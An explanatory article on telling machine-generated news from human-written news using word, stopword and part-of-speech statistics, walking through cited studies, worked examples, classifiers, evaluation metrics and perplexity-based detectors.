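# Telling machine-generated news from human-written news by word and part-of-speech statistics

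## How a news article is turned into word and tag counts

Detecting machine-generated news means deciding, from the text alone, whether a journalist or a language model wrote an article. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and writes by making one such prediction after another. The chatbot ChatGPT runs on one. Some detection methods look only at an article's style, not at what it reports. They measure quantities such as the share of words that are nouns, how often "the" or "would" appears, and the length of sentences. Journalists and models differ in these measurements, mostly by small amounts, and a simple statistical program can learn from labelled examples which values are typical of each. Researchers call that program a detector, the model behind a text its generator, and each number computed from the text a feature.

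Iaquinta and von Atzingen (2023), in *Detection of News Written by the ChatGPT through Authorship Attribution*, give two reasons for wanting a detector. In 2023, ChatGPT would write up whatever a user supplied without checking it, which made false news easy to produce, and readers who know this may stop trusting honest outlets as well. Readers are also bad at detecting machine-written news unaided. When Iaquinta and von Atzingen had 63 people judge five articles each, the participants got 57.78% right on average, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

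Researchers need human and machine articles about the same events, because otherwise a detector may learn only differences in topic. Iaquinta and von Atzingen asked ChatGPT to summarise 623 technology stories from the BBC, TechCrunch and The Verge, and then to write a new story from each summary. Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024), in *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, gave six models a New York Times headline and the first three words of the opening paragraph, and had them continue the text. A model working from a summary has most of the reporter's facts, while a model working from a headline has to invent the rest. Some apparent differences in style in the second study may therefore come from missing facts.

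### The Federalist papers

Stylometry, the measurement of writing style by counting, began with disputes over who wrote a document. In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 77 anonymous essays to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the American constitution, and Hamilton and Madison each had a claim to the same twelve. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, tried to settle the dispute by counting words. Sentence length did not help, because an earlier count had found averages of 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison. Words like "war" were risky because their rate depends on an essay's subject. Common words with little meaning of their own worked better. Hamilton wrote "upon" about three times in every thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand, and a handful of very common words, including "to", "by", "of" and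 "there", did even better as a group. Mosteller and Wallace concluded that Madison wrote all twelve, with odds of 80 to 1 in the weakest case. They were comparing two men with fairly steady habits, whereas a news detector has to recognize the writing of many different journalists.

### Tokens and stopwords

The first step is to split the text into tokens, each of which is a word or a punctuation mark. Take this sentence:

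*The city council voted on Tuesday to close two libraries, and officials said the buildings would be sold next year.*

A sentence with 20 words, a comma and a full stop has 22 tokens if each word and punctuation mark counts as one. Programs handle contractions differently. Nothman, Qin and Yurchak (2018), in *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages*, report that one popular package keeps "hasn't" whole, another reduces it to "hasn", and a third splits it into "has" and "n't".

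The next step is to count stopwords, the very common words on a fixed list. Programmers mostly wrote these lists to remove the words from texts. The manual of NLTK (the Natural Language Toolkit), a free Python library that many studies use, explains that stopwords have little content of their own and that their presence "fails to distinguish" one text from another. This is true when sorting texts by topic, but the Federalist work found nearly the opposite for authors, and the textbook chapter *Stop words* notes that these words are often important for identifying an author or a genre. Stylometric studies therefore keep stopwords and divide their number by the number of tokens to get the stopword ratio.

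The stopword ratio depends on the list. *Stop words with NLTK*, an online tutorial, prints a version of the NLTK list that contains "the", "on", "to", "and" and "be" but not "would". By that list, the library sentence has six stopwords, counting "the" twice, and a ratio of 6/22, or 27.3%. Snowball's *An English stop word list*, from a project that makes language tools for search software, includes "would", which raises the count to seven and the ratio to 31.8%. Snowball also names "said" and "two" among the most common words in English but leaves them off its list. Including them would raise the ratio to 9/22, or 40.9%. Capital letters can also change the count. The tutorial's code misses "This" at the start of a sentence because the list is in lower case. The same error here would miss the opening "The" and lower the NLTK ratio to 22.7%.

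| List and treatment | Stopwords found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| NLTK, capitals ignored | the, on, to, and, the, be | 27.3% |
| NLTK, capitals left as they are | on, to, and, the, be | 22.7% |
| Snowball, capitals ignored | the, on, to, and, the, would, be | 31.8% |

Longer texts have the same problem. An earlier edition of the manual, NLTK's *Accessing Text Corpora and Lexical Resources*, reported that the stop word list at the time covered a third of the words in a collection of Reuters news. The 2019 edition puts the figure at "over a quarter". The older list included "already", "also", "although" and "always", none of which are in the tutorial's list. "Also" is one of the words that helped distinguish Hamilton's writing from Madison's.

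Nothman and colleagues compared 52 English stopword lists, ranging from 24 to 988 words. Together the lists contain 2,066 different words, but only 64 of these appear on more than four-fifths of the lists. They also found that some lists don't match the software used with them. NLTK's tokeniser produces the token "n't", but its stopword list has no such entry, so "does not" counts as two stopwords and "doesn't" as one. Using contractions therefore lowers a writer's stopword ratio.

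The choice of stopword list does limited harm within a single study, because the study uses the same list for human and machine articles. It becomes a problem when someone applies a number from one study to another. For example, a claim that machine news has a stopword ratio above 40% can't be interpreted without knowing which list was used.

### Tagging parts of speech

A part-of-speech tag is a label for a word's grammatical class in its sentence. Many English words belong to several classes, so a dictionary alone is not enough to tag them. "Close" can be a verb, an adjective ("a close vote") or a noun ("the close of trading"). A program called a tagger learns to assign tags from sentences that people labelled by hand. It scores the possible tags for each word using clues such as the word itself, its ending, its neighbours and often the tags it has just assigned, then picks the tag with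 the highest score. In the library sentence, "close" comes between "to" and "two libraries", where verbs are common and adjectives are rare. Newer taggers use a neural network that processes the whole sentence. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues chose English news partly because taggers are very accurate on it.

They use a scheme of 17 universal tags. Under that scheme the library sentence comes out as follows.

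| Tag | Tokens | Count | Share of 22 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | city, council, libraries, officials, buildings, year | 6 | 27.3% |
| Verb | voted, close, said, sold | 4 | 18.2% |
| Auxiliary | would, be | 2 | 9.1% |
| Determiner | The, the | 2 | 9.1% |
| Punctuation | comma, full stop | 2 | 9.1% |
| Six other tags | Tuesday, on, to, two, and, next | 1 each | 4.5% each |

The last column gives the tag distribution, which also depends on a convention. The universal scheme puts "Tuesday" in a separate class for proper nouns; a scheme that groups it with the other nouns gives a noun share of 7/22, or 31.8%. Counting only modal verbs, as Iaquinta and von Atzingen do, includes "would" but leaves out "be".

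Dividing counts by the number of tokens makes long and short articles comparable, but the resulting shares are less reliable for short ones. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues found that auxiliaries make up 3.8% of tokens in human news and between 5.4% and 6.0% in the output of the models they tested, a gap of about two percentage points. In a 22-token sentence, one extra auxiliary raises the share by 4.5 points. If words fell at random, the typical error in a share p measured on n tokens would be √(p(1−p)/n). For a true share of 4%, that is 4.2 points at 22 tokens, 1.4 points at 200 tokens and 0.8 points at 600. The gap can therefore be detected in a full-length article, but barely in a lead paragraph and not in a single sentence. The real error is larger because writers and subjects also vary. Mosteller and Wallace found that the rates of "an" and "upon" varied across Hamilton's essays about as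 much as chance predicts, but those of "may" and "his" varied more.

Their experience also bears on which tags to trust. The contents list of their later book, as given by the bookseller Booktopia, records that in early counts on the Federalist, the percentages of nouns and adjectives helped somewhat to tell the writers apart. Mosteller and Wallace considered pronouns and auxiliary verbs "dangerously contextual". A story about a council's plans, for example, needs "would be" and "will" in a way that a report of last night's match does not. A detector that relies on auxiliaries therefore has to be trained on human and machine articles about the same subjects.

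### Vocabulary and the length of a text

Another common feature is lexical diversity, or how varied the vocabulary is. The obvious measure is the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. In the library sentence only "the" repeats, so the ratio is 19/20, or 0.95. The next sentence might be *The council said the sale of the buildings would pay for a new library.* Half of its 14 words have already occurred, so the ratio for the two sentences together drops to 26/34, or 0.76.

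The ratio of distinct words to total words falls as a text gets longer, even if the style stays the same. Writers repeat common words such as "the" and return to the same subject, so later sentences tend to add fewer new words. As a rule of thumb, vocabulary grows roughly with the square root of length, so a text four times as long has half the ratio. If the machine articles in a collection happen to be shorter than the human ones, a detector trained on this ratio will learn to separate them by length rather than style. Iaquinta and von Atzingen guarded against length effects by telling ChatGPT to stay within 50 words of the original's length.

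Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues use two corrections for text length. Both count dictionary forms, so "library" and "libraries" are the same word. For the standardised type-token ratio, they join all the texts from one source, split the result into segments of 1,000 tokens, compute the ratio in each segment and average the ratios. Because every segment has the same length, differences in text length don't affect the score. Human news scored 0.491, and the models scored between 0.424 and 0.466.

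The second correction, the Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity (MTLD), instead measures how much text it takes for the ratio of distinct words to all words to fall to a fixed value. The program goes through the text word by word, updating the ratio, and each time the ratio drops below 0.72, it ends that stretch and starts a new one. MTLD is the average length of a stretch, computed once from the beginning of the text and once from the end. Human news averaged 96.5 tokens per stretch. The closest model, the largest of Meta's LLaMA family, reached 94.6, and Falcon 7B only 57.4.

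The best model's MTLD is much closer to the journalists' than to the worst model's, so vocabulary is an unreliable sign of machine writing in general. The first measure, the standardised ratio, is computed on 1,000-token segments, and because the models wrote at most 200 tokens per article, each segment spans at least five articles. The ratio therefore describes a source's output in bulk, and a detector cannot compute it for one short news item.

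### From a list of numbers to a label

The article is now a short list of numbers, such as a stopword ratio, a noun share and an average sentence length. Iaquinta and von Atzingen use 13 of them. Developers often rescale the numbers so that a sentence length of 22 does not outweigh an auxiliary share of 0.09. A classifier then uses the list to label the article.

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds the products and a constant to get a score z. It converts the score into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training finds the weights that make the correct labels of the training articles as probable as possible. As an invented example, suppose the weights are +0.9 for each percentage point of auxiliaries and −0.4 for each point of nouns, with a constant of 3.3. An article with 6% auxiliaries and 18% nouns scores 5.4 − 7.2 + 3.3 = 1.5, which corresponds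 to a 0.82 probability that it is machine-written. An article with 4% auxiliaries and 20% nouns scores −1.1, a probability of 0.25.

Mosteller and Wallace used a similar weighted sum in one of their analyses. Each word's weight grew with the difference between the two authors' rates of using it, and shrank as either author's rate varied more. They set each weight separately, as if words were unrelated. Logistic regression sets all the weights together, which matters for news features because they overlap. For example, every "the" raises both the stopword ratio and the determiner share.

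Boosted trees classify an article by adding up the scores of many decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether auxiliaries exceed 4.7% and, if so, whether nouns fall below 18%, and each path through the tests ends in a small positive or negative score. Training adds trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. This lets a feature count in some articles and not in others, for example a high pronoun share only where sentences are long. Logistic regression can do this only if someone adds the combination by hand. However, trees can also fit chance patterns in a small training set.

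### Scoring a detector

In a hypothetical test on 1,000 articles, journalists wrote 900 and a model wrote 100. The detector catches 80 of the machine-written articles and wrongly flags 45 of the human-written ones.

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right, here (80 + 855)/1,000, or 93.5%. It makes detectors look better than they are when one class is rare, since a program that always answered "human" would score 90%. The false positive rate is the share of human articles that the detector flags, here 45/900, or 5%. Even at that rate, journalists wrote 45 of the 125 flagged articles, more than a third.

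Macro F1 corrects for the imbalance. For each class, precision is the fraction of articles given that label that are correctly labeled, and recall is the fraction of articles in that class that get the label. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The machine class has precision 0.64 and recall 0.80, so its F1 is 0.71; the human class has an F1 of 0.96. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two, 0.84, compared with 0.47 for the program that always answers "human".

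AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a random machine article a higher score than a random human one, so it needs no cut-off between "human" and "machine". Random guessing gives 0.5. If two machine articles score 0.9 and 0.6, and two human articles score 0.7 and 0.2, the machine article scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms at whatever cut-off a newspaper would use.

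All of these numbers depend on where the test articles come from. A test is in-domain if the articles match the training material in kind and generator, such as technology stories from the same three sites with ChatGPT as the machine author. It is out-of-domain if something is new, such as a sports page or a different model. Mosteller and Wallace's 1963 study shows why the distinction matters. They chose their words and weights on 48 papers and then tested them on 48 others, and the gap between the two authors' average scores shrank from 6.9 standard deviations to 4.5. The word "upon" still separated the authors well. Two groups of words that they had marked beforehand as possibly tied to subject matter lost most of their ability to do so, with one falling from 2.7 to 0.9.

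The kind of generator also matters. A base model has only learned to continue text, so a researcher gives it a headline and a few opening words. The LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral models used by Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues are base models, all from 2023. An instruction-tuned model, such as ChatGPT, has been trained further to follow requests, so a user can ask it for a 600-word story. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues excluded such models to avoid confounding their results with the effects of that extra training. Their figures for vocabulary and auxiliaries therefore describe how base models continue a headline, and a chatbot's news copy may differ from a journalist's in other ways.

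## The view that simple counts are enough

An ordinary laptop can split an article into tokens, tag them, divide a few counts and train a small classifier. People who favour this approach think a detector should need little more than that. *Feature-based detection of automated language models* (Fröhling and Zubiaga, 2021) made the argument before ChatGPT existed, based on what a detector must do in practice. It must be accurate while flagging few human writers, because an automatic filter that misjudges people blocks their writing. It must also be cheap, easy to set up and able to cope with generators, subjects and settings that were absent from its training. Most detectors of the time ran a large language model over the text, which many people could not afford. Counting features requires neither the generator nor a substitute for it.

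An editor can also see how a detector based on counts reached its score. The invented logistic regression described earlier added 0.9 to an article's score for each percentage point of auxiliaries and subtracted 0.4 for each point of nouns. Suppose a typical article has 5% auxiliaries and 19% nouns, and the detector flags one with 6% and 18%. Its score is 1.3 above the typical article's, with 0.9 coming from auxiliaries and 0.4 from nouns, and the editor can check both figures by hand. Boosted trees have no fixed weights, but a method called Shapley Additive Explanations gives a similar breakdown. For each feature, it averages how much the score changes when that feature's value becomes known, over all the orders in which the values could become known. Either breakdown shows the editor why the detector flagged the article, but not whether it was right.

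Supporters differ in how much they claim for the approach. *DependencyAI* (2026) uses dependency relations, the grammatical links between words, such as the link between "close" and its object "libraries". It presents this method as an interpretable baseline, not a replacement for neural detectors. In *Seeing Through AI's Lens*, Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2024) looked for cues that readers could use themselves. They collected 39,000 news articles by people and four language models, ranked words and tags by how well each separated human from machine-generated articles, and found that logistic regression was highly accurate with a small set of top-ranked terms.

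### Early results on GPT-2, GPT-3 and Grover

Fröhling and Zubiaga based their features on known weaknesses of the language models of 2019 and 2020. Those models produced repetitive text, so the features include the stopword ratio, the share of words on a list of the most common English words, and the overlap in words and tags between neighbouring sentences. The models also tended to repeat a name where a human writer would switch to "the mayor" or "she", so Fröhling and Zubiaga counted tags, names and the chains of expressions that refer to the same person or thing.

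They also expected machine text to stray from its topic. For every person or thing in a text, their program recorded whether it was the subject, was the object, had another role or was absent in each sentence, then counted how often each of the 16 possible transitions between consecutive sentences occurred. They used a dictionary of themes to measure whether the text kept to a few topics, counted syllables, punctuation and paragraphs, and applied readability formulas. A small neural network used these measures to classify the texts.

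The machine text came from two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2, from GPT-3, and from Grover, a model that writes in the form of news articles. The training data included 250,000 texts from each GPT-2 version, but only 1,604 from GPT-3 and 8,000 from Grover, each set matched with an equal number of human texts. Fröhling and Zubiaga also varied how GPT-2 chose its words. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the program can draw either from all of these words, which occasionally produces a very unlikely one, or from only the 40 most probable, which makes the text more repetitive. The table gives the accuracy of four of their detectors. Guessing would score about 50%.

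| Training texts | Small GPT-2, full list | Small GPT-2, top 40 | GPT-3 | Grover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2, full list | 89.7% | 48.7% | 47.5% | 47.9% |
| Small GPT-2, top 40 | 33.8% | 92.7% | 53.7% | 50.2% |
| GPT-3 | 43.6% | 73.6% | 77.9% | 58.9% |
| Grover | 33.3% | 66.2% | 53.7% | 69.2% |

The detectors worked best on the generator they had trained on, and several did worse than guessing on others. One detector trained on text sampled from a model's 40 most likely next words. On text sampled from the same model's full vocabulary, its AUROC was 0.25, so in three out of four pairs of human and machine texts it gave the human text the higher machine score. Presumably it had learned that common words and repetition indicate a machine. Full-vocabulary text has less of both than human writing, so that rule would rate the human text as more machine-like. A user can change the sampling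 setting without changing the model.

Detectors did work across different sizes of the same model. A detector trained on top-40 text from the largest GPT-2 scored 85.8% on that model and 90.8% on the smallest. Fröhling and Zubiaga therefore hoped that features that take little compute could be a "first line-of-defense" when a developer releases a bigger version of a known model. A detector trained on all the sources together scored 75.5% on a mixed test set, but only 51.0% on GPT-3 text.

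Grover matters most for news, and it was the hardest generator to detect. Fröhling and Zubiaga got 69.2% with their features and 72.4% after adding a second detector that used weighted word counts. They note that two neural detectors from other work also had trouble with Grover's text, reaching 73.1% and 70.1%. On text from the largest GPT-2, sampled from its full vocabulary, their best combination was 18 points behind a neural detector's 96.6%, although that detector had the advantage of longer test texts. By 2021, the approach met the requirement of using little computing power but largely failed the one about new generators.

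### Thirteen numbers for a ChatGPT article

ChatGPT let ordinary users ask for a news story. Iaquinta and von Atzingen tested the simplest form of the approach on its output. Their 623 human articles came from TechCrunch (252), the BBC (203) and The Verge (168), all from the first half of 2022 or the first four months of 2023. GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, wrote a counterpart to each article from a summary. The researchers randomly divided the resulting 1,246 articles into 870 for training, 186 for choosing settings and 190 for testing.

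For two of their detectors they reduced each article to 13 numbers. Four describe the tokens:

- the share that are punctuation
- the stopword ratio
- the average number of tokens in a sentence
- the average length of a token

The other nine of the 13 numbers are the shares of adjectives, nouns, conjunctions, prepositions, adverbs, question words such as "which", modal verbs, determiners and verbs. Boosted trees labelled 81.05% of the test articles correctly, and a neural network with two layers of 16 and 8 units labelled 83.15%. Larger networks did no better, which suggests that the 13 numbers contain little more that would help separate machine-generated from human-written news.

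The third detector received each article as a sequence of part-of-speech tags in their original order instead of as ratios, so "The city council voted" became determiner, noun, noun, verb. The classifier was a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items. This one was bidirectional, meaning it read the sequence once from each end. It reached 91.57% without seeing any of the articles' words.

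| Detector | Input | Correct out of 190 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 13 ratios and averages | 154 | 81.05% |
| Small neural network | 13 ratios and averages | 158 | 83.15% |
| Recurrent network | Sequence of tags | 174 | 91.57% |

The 63 human readers judged articles from the same test set and got 57.78% right. They relied on their own impressions, whereas the detectors had learned from 870 labelled examples, so the difference in accuracy is partly due to practice.

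### What tag order adds

The improvement from 83% to 92% suggests that the order of tags carries information that their totals leave out. Two articles can have the same shares of nouns, verbs and conjunctions even if one writer opens sentences with a noun phrase and the other with a subordinate clause. Chantal Shaib and her colleagues at Northeastern University have found a likely source of such differences. When they asked a range of models for texts such as news summaries, the models reused certain sequences of parts of speech, which the researchers call syntactic templates. The most common sequences varied so much between models that Byron Wallace, who worked on the study, compared them to a signature. A detector that learns one model's templates may therefore miss another's.

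However, Iaquinta and von Atzingen also changed several things besides the order. Their recurrent network received NLTK's full tag set, which they count as 226 categories, instead of nine broad groups. The full set can, for example, separate past-tense from present-tense verbs, which a single verb share cannot. The network was also a larger and different kind of classifier, and it did not receive the stopword ratio or token length.

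The network also had less text to work from. Iaquinta and von Atzingen fixed every sequence at 200 tags, about a third of the median test article's 626.5 tokens. They describe adding zeros to short articles but do not say which part of a long one they kept, which could matter because the opening and ending of a news story follow different conventions. They did not train a boosted-tree model on counts of all 226 tags from the same 200 tokens, which would have isolated the effect of tag order.

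Ngouanfouo (2025), in *Détection automatisée de textes générés par l'intelligence artificielle*, a master's thesis in French, comes closer to that comparison. He used English texts from SemEval-2024, a public research competition whose collection is not specifically news. His network looked for short patterns in the sequence of tags, including punctuation and spaces, and averaged 87.19% over 20 training runs. He then combined tags with a list of numbers that a neural language model computes to represent a whole text. The best version with tag sequences reached 95.16%, and the best with plain tag counts reached 92.27%. Order added about three points, compared with more than eight between Iaquinta and von Atzingen's networks. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the language model's numbers already reflect some information about order, but they make it unlikely that order alone explains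 all of the earlier gain.

### How much 190 test articles can show

With 190 articles, an accuracy of 91.57% has a standard error of √(0.916 × 0.084 / 190), or about two percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 88% to 96%. The small network beat the boosted trees by four articles, which is well within chance. The recurrent network beat the small network by 16 articles, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

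The calculation assumes that future articles will resemble the test articles. In this study, the articles came from the same three outlets and covered the same field, and one generator produced all the machine-written ones from a single prompt. Iaquinta and von Atzingen acknowledge that they did not test on any other news site. Some of the human articles appeared after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so their "human" label is a little less certain.

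The random split is also a problem because Iaquinta and von Atzingen did not keep the two versions of a story together. A journalist's article could be in the test set while ChatGPT's version was in the training set. With 870 of the 1,246 articles in training, about 70% of the test articles would have had their counterpart there. Overlap between training and test material usually inflates a score. Here it could lower the score, because the matching article in training always has the opposite label, and a detector that memorised a story's subject would tend to mislabel the other version. Either way, the test does not measure how the detectors perform on events that are new to them.

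Iaquinta and von Atzingen also report only accuracy, but an editor would want to know how many of the misclassified articles were by journalists and how many by ChatGPT. The recurrent network made 16 mistakes. If these were split equally, it wrongly flagged about 8% of the journalists' articles. Fröhling and Zubiaga had warned against judging a detector by accuracy alone for this reason.

### Grouping articles without labels

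In *The Power of Patterns in Detecting News Articles Written by AI*, Sicard-Noel, Wu and Wu (2025) of San José State University tried to detect machine-written news without the labelled articles that a detector normally learns from. They turned each article into two kinds of vector, one based on part-of-speech tags and the other an embedding, which is a representation of the text's meaning produced by a neural model, in this case OpenAI's. They then applied clustering, which groups items by similarity alone.

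The simplest of their methods, K-means, assigns each article to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats. A Gaussian mixture model treats each group as a cloud with its own width and shape, and estimates which cloud an article most probably belongs to. That would help if one author's articles were tightly packed and the other's spread out, since a journalist's article on the edge of the wide cloud may be closer to the centre of the narrow one. Sicard-Noel and colleagues obtained 99.6% accuracy with the mixture model. They report that it far outperformed Ghostbuster, a detector that needs more computation, which Verma, Fleisig and colleagues (2024) offered to teachers and to readers wary of ghostwritten articles.

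The 99.6% figure supports the case for counting only to the extent that the tag vectors produced it, because an embedding is not a count and an editor cannot inspect it in the same way. Clustering also finds whatever difference is largest in a collection. That can be authorship when one chatbot wrote all the machine articles, but in a newspaper's daily intake it might equally be the difference between sport and politics. Sicard-Noel and colleagues used ChatGPT and left other generators, including Gemini and LLaMA, to future work.

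A master's project by Sicard-Noel (2025), *Detecting AI-Generated News Articles Using Unsupervised Machine Learning Algorithms*, includes a method that uses only counts but still takes order into account. It builds a table of how often each part-of-speech tag follows each other tag, called a transition matrix, and calculates how probable an article's sequence of tags is under that table. In an invented example, the phrase "the buildings would be sold" is tagged determiner, noun, auxiliary, auxiliary, verb. If an auxiliary follows a noun 8% of the time in human news and 12% in machine news, an auxiliary follows another auxiliary 10% of the time in human news and 15% in machine news, and the other steps are equally common in both, then the phrase is 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, times as probable under the machine table as under the human one. Multiplying such ratios through a whole article can turn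 small differences into strong evidence, but the total exaggerates the strength of that evidence because neighbouring pairs of tags overlap.

Sicard-Noel combined several classifiers and reached 96.5% overall on text from Google's Gemini, compared with 92.9% for Ghostbuster. Every classifier had difficulty with articles that mixed human and AI writing.

### Ten sentences of encyclopedia text

With more features and stricter testing, the approach can do very well in a narrow setting. In *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples*, Przystalski, Argasiński and colleagues (2025) used the introductions to about 2,400 Wikipedia articles. These came from a 2022 version or were chosen to avoid text written after chatbots spread. The researchers asked six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 3, to describe the same terms in ten sentences. Most samples had between 140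 and 250 tokens, making them much shorter than Iaquinta and von Atzingen's news articles. Each topic appeared only in training or only in testing, which avoids the problem of split pairs.

Przystalski and colleagues used boosted trees to compare two sets of features. The first was a ready-made list of 196 measures, such as tenses, types of pronoun and the type-token ratio. The second was 3,000 features that a program generated by counting n-grams. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive items, such as the tags determiner–noun–auxiliary for "the buildings would". Counting n-grams keeps some of the order that a tag distribution loses, and a person can still look up the number for each feature. The trees separated Wikipedia text from GPT-4 text with 94% accuracy using the ready-made list and 98% using the n-grams. For the other five models, the n-grams gave 99% or more.

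Some of the signal came from the text being encyclopedic, though. Wikipedia introductions are full of dates and proper names, while the models were given only the term and had to write from memory. A journalist's article and a chatbot's rewrite of the same facts would differ less in their dates and names. The human samples also had more varied grammar than a single model's output because many volunteers wrote them.

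Explanations helped the researchers find a problem that a detector giving only a verdict would have hidden. When they examined which features mattered most, they found that redundant spaces helped to identify LLaMA 2. Such marks come from how software handles text and have little to do with style, so the researchers removed the features containing them from the human-or-machine tests.

Przystalski and colleagues also left one model's text out of training at a time and measured how much of it the detector caught. The detector caught 88.2% of samples from GPT-4 (the most capable of the models), 94.1% from LLaMA 3 and more than 99% from each of the other four. Performance fell much further when the kind of text changed. On a public benchmark whose training texts were tweets, how-to articles and legal documents and whose test texts were reviews and news, the n-gram detector had a macro F1 of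 0.54. A simple logistic regression baseline scored 0.66 and the best entry 0.81.

### Half a million training texts

Some of the same researchers responded to that result by collecting far more data. For *StylOch at PAN*, Ochab, Matias and colleagues (2025) assembled 563,571 texts from public collections, including news, and did not tell the classifier which genre or model a text came from. Their detector, StylOch, counts runs of up to three dictionary forms and up to four tags, pairs of grammatically linked words, and markers of grammar such as tense. It leaves names out of the word counts to avoid simply learning topics. The full system has 4,594 features, and the largest boosted-tree model takes up less than four megabytes. Ochab and colleagues chose n-grams over the ready-made list because the list had consistently scored lower, although its entries are easier to interpret.

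They entered StylOch in the 2025 detection contest at PAN, a series of public competitions on identifying authors. *Overview of the "Voight-Kampff" Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a deliberately difficult test. The organisers used 14 generators, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and kept all texts by OpenAI's o1 models out of the training material. Some of the machine texts were disguised, for example by prompting the model to write like a seven-year-old. The test had more than 5,000 texts, mostly essays and 19th-century fiction, and included 272 human and 273 machine-written news articles.

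StylOch came 15th of 24 teams, averaging 0.897 over five measures that each run from 0 to 1. The organisers' baseline was simpler and scored higher, at 0.922. It counted 1,000 short sequences, giving less weight to those found in most texts, and beat 16 of the teams, several of which had adapted neural language models to the task. Other entries show that the number of features mattered little. Jimeno-Gonzalez and colleagues used word frequencies and a list much like Iaquinta and von Atzingen's, with function words, sentence and word length and tag shares. Larson used only the 40 most frequent single items and pairs and 15 punctuation features.

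| Entry | What it uses | Mean score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macko (winner) | Neural language model adapted to detection | 0.989 | 0.6% |
| Organisers' baseline | 1,000 weighted counts of short sequences | 0.922 | 10.6% |
| Jimeno-Gonzalez and colleagues | Style counts and word frequencies | 0.901 | 2.9% |
| StylOch | 4,594 n-gram and grammar features | 0.897 | 12.4% |
| Larson | A few dozen common items and punctuation marks | 0.885 | 23.4% |
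| Binoculars baseline | Word probabilities from two language models | 0.863 | 26.3% |

StylOch scored only 0.012 higher than Larson's detector despite using thousands more features and far more training data, although it wrongly flagged about half as many human texts. All three counting entries scored above Binoculars, which needs two large language models to run, so more computing did not guarantee a better detector. The winner's lead is much harder to dismiss, because Bevendorff and colleagues found that the winning system performed well on nearly every part of the test, while most other systems' results varied widely from one part to another.

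StylOch's AUROC fell from 0.958 on ordinary test texts to 0.884 on the most heavily disguised set, where its accuracy, with partial credit for declining to answer, was only 0.625. Ochab and colleagues suggest adding disguised examples to the training data, and say their system gives up the better generalisation of neural detectors for lower cost and clearer explanations. At the contest's false positive rates, an editor checking 1,000 articles by human reporters would get about 124 false alarms with StylOch and six with the winning detector.

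## The view that detectors should learn from the raw text

Counting words and tags discards most of the information in an article. Iaquinta and von Atzingen reduced a typical 600-word story to 13 numbers, which would be almost the same for *The city council voted on Tuesday to close two libraries* and *The village board agreed on Monday to sell two tractors*, because both sentences have the same stopwords and the same tags in the same order. Many researchers therefore build detectors that learn from the text itself. A tagger uses only the words to assign tags, so a network that has the words can in principle find any pattern in the tags. It can also use word choice, stock phrases and the way one paragraph leads to the next, but it is hard to tell which of these patterns it found.

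### Scoring how predictable each word is

Generators mostly pick from the most probable next words, because text drawn from less probable ones soon stops making sense, while people use unlikely words more often. A detector can exploit this by running a language model over a finished article and recording how probable each word was, given the words before it. Perplexity sums up the result in one number:

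PPL = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

T is the number of tokens, and P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose four words in a row had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.02. Their perplexity is 8.0, about the same as if each word had been picked from eight equally likely ones. If the fourth word were more predictable, with a probability of 0.4, the perplexity would fall to 3.8.

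Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, used the smallest GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of answers that people and ChatGPT gave to the same questions. The median was 44 for people and 11 for ChatGPT. Ranking the answers by perplexity alone gave an AUROC of 0.91, without any labelled examples.

Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) built GLTR (Giant Language model Test Room), a tool that shows these probabilities to readers. It colours each word by its rank among GPT-2's predictions: green for the ten most likely words, yellow for the rest of the top 100, red for the rest of the top 1,000 and purple for anything less likely. Charts show each word's probability relative to the top prediction, and how widely the model spread its probability over the possible words. A machine-written passage comes out mostly green and yellow. Words from outside the top 100 were 2.4 times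 as common in the human texts as in the machine-written ones.

Gehrmann and colleagues tried the tool on 35 students, who had 90 seconds to decide which of five texts were real. The students got 54% right without the colours and 72% with them. Everyone did the coloured round second, after a short tutorial, so practice may explain some of the gain.

They also compared word ranks with plain word counts, using each as input to a logistic regression. They took 50 texts from each of six sources, trained on four sources at a time and tested on the other two. Ranks reached an AUROC of 0.87 and word counts 0.63. The counts covered every word, so they probably reflected subject matter, which differs greatly between children's books, science abstracts and sports reports. Counts of stopwords and part-of-speech tags would have been a stronger baseline.

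GLTR performed poorly when *J-Guard* (Kumarage, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2023) later tested it on news from six generators. Its AUROC averaged 0.60 and fell below 0.5 on GPT-3 and Grover. Raw predictability can mislead because an unusual subject makes any text look unpredictable. A chatbot's story about a rare parasite contains surprising words because the user asked for that subject. Binoculars, the two-model baseline from the PAN contest, corrects for this. *SPADE* (2026) describes the method as dividing the text's perplexity by a cross-perplexity, which measures how unlikely one model's predictions are under the other. A strange subject should raise both figures, so the ratio stays low for machine text. Fast-DetectGPT, a 2024 method, compares the probability of the actual words with that of the alternatives a model would have produced in the same places.

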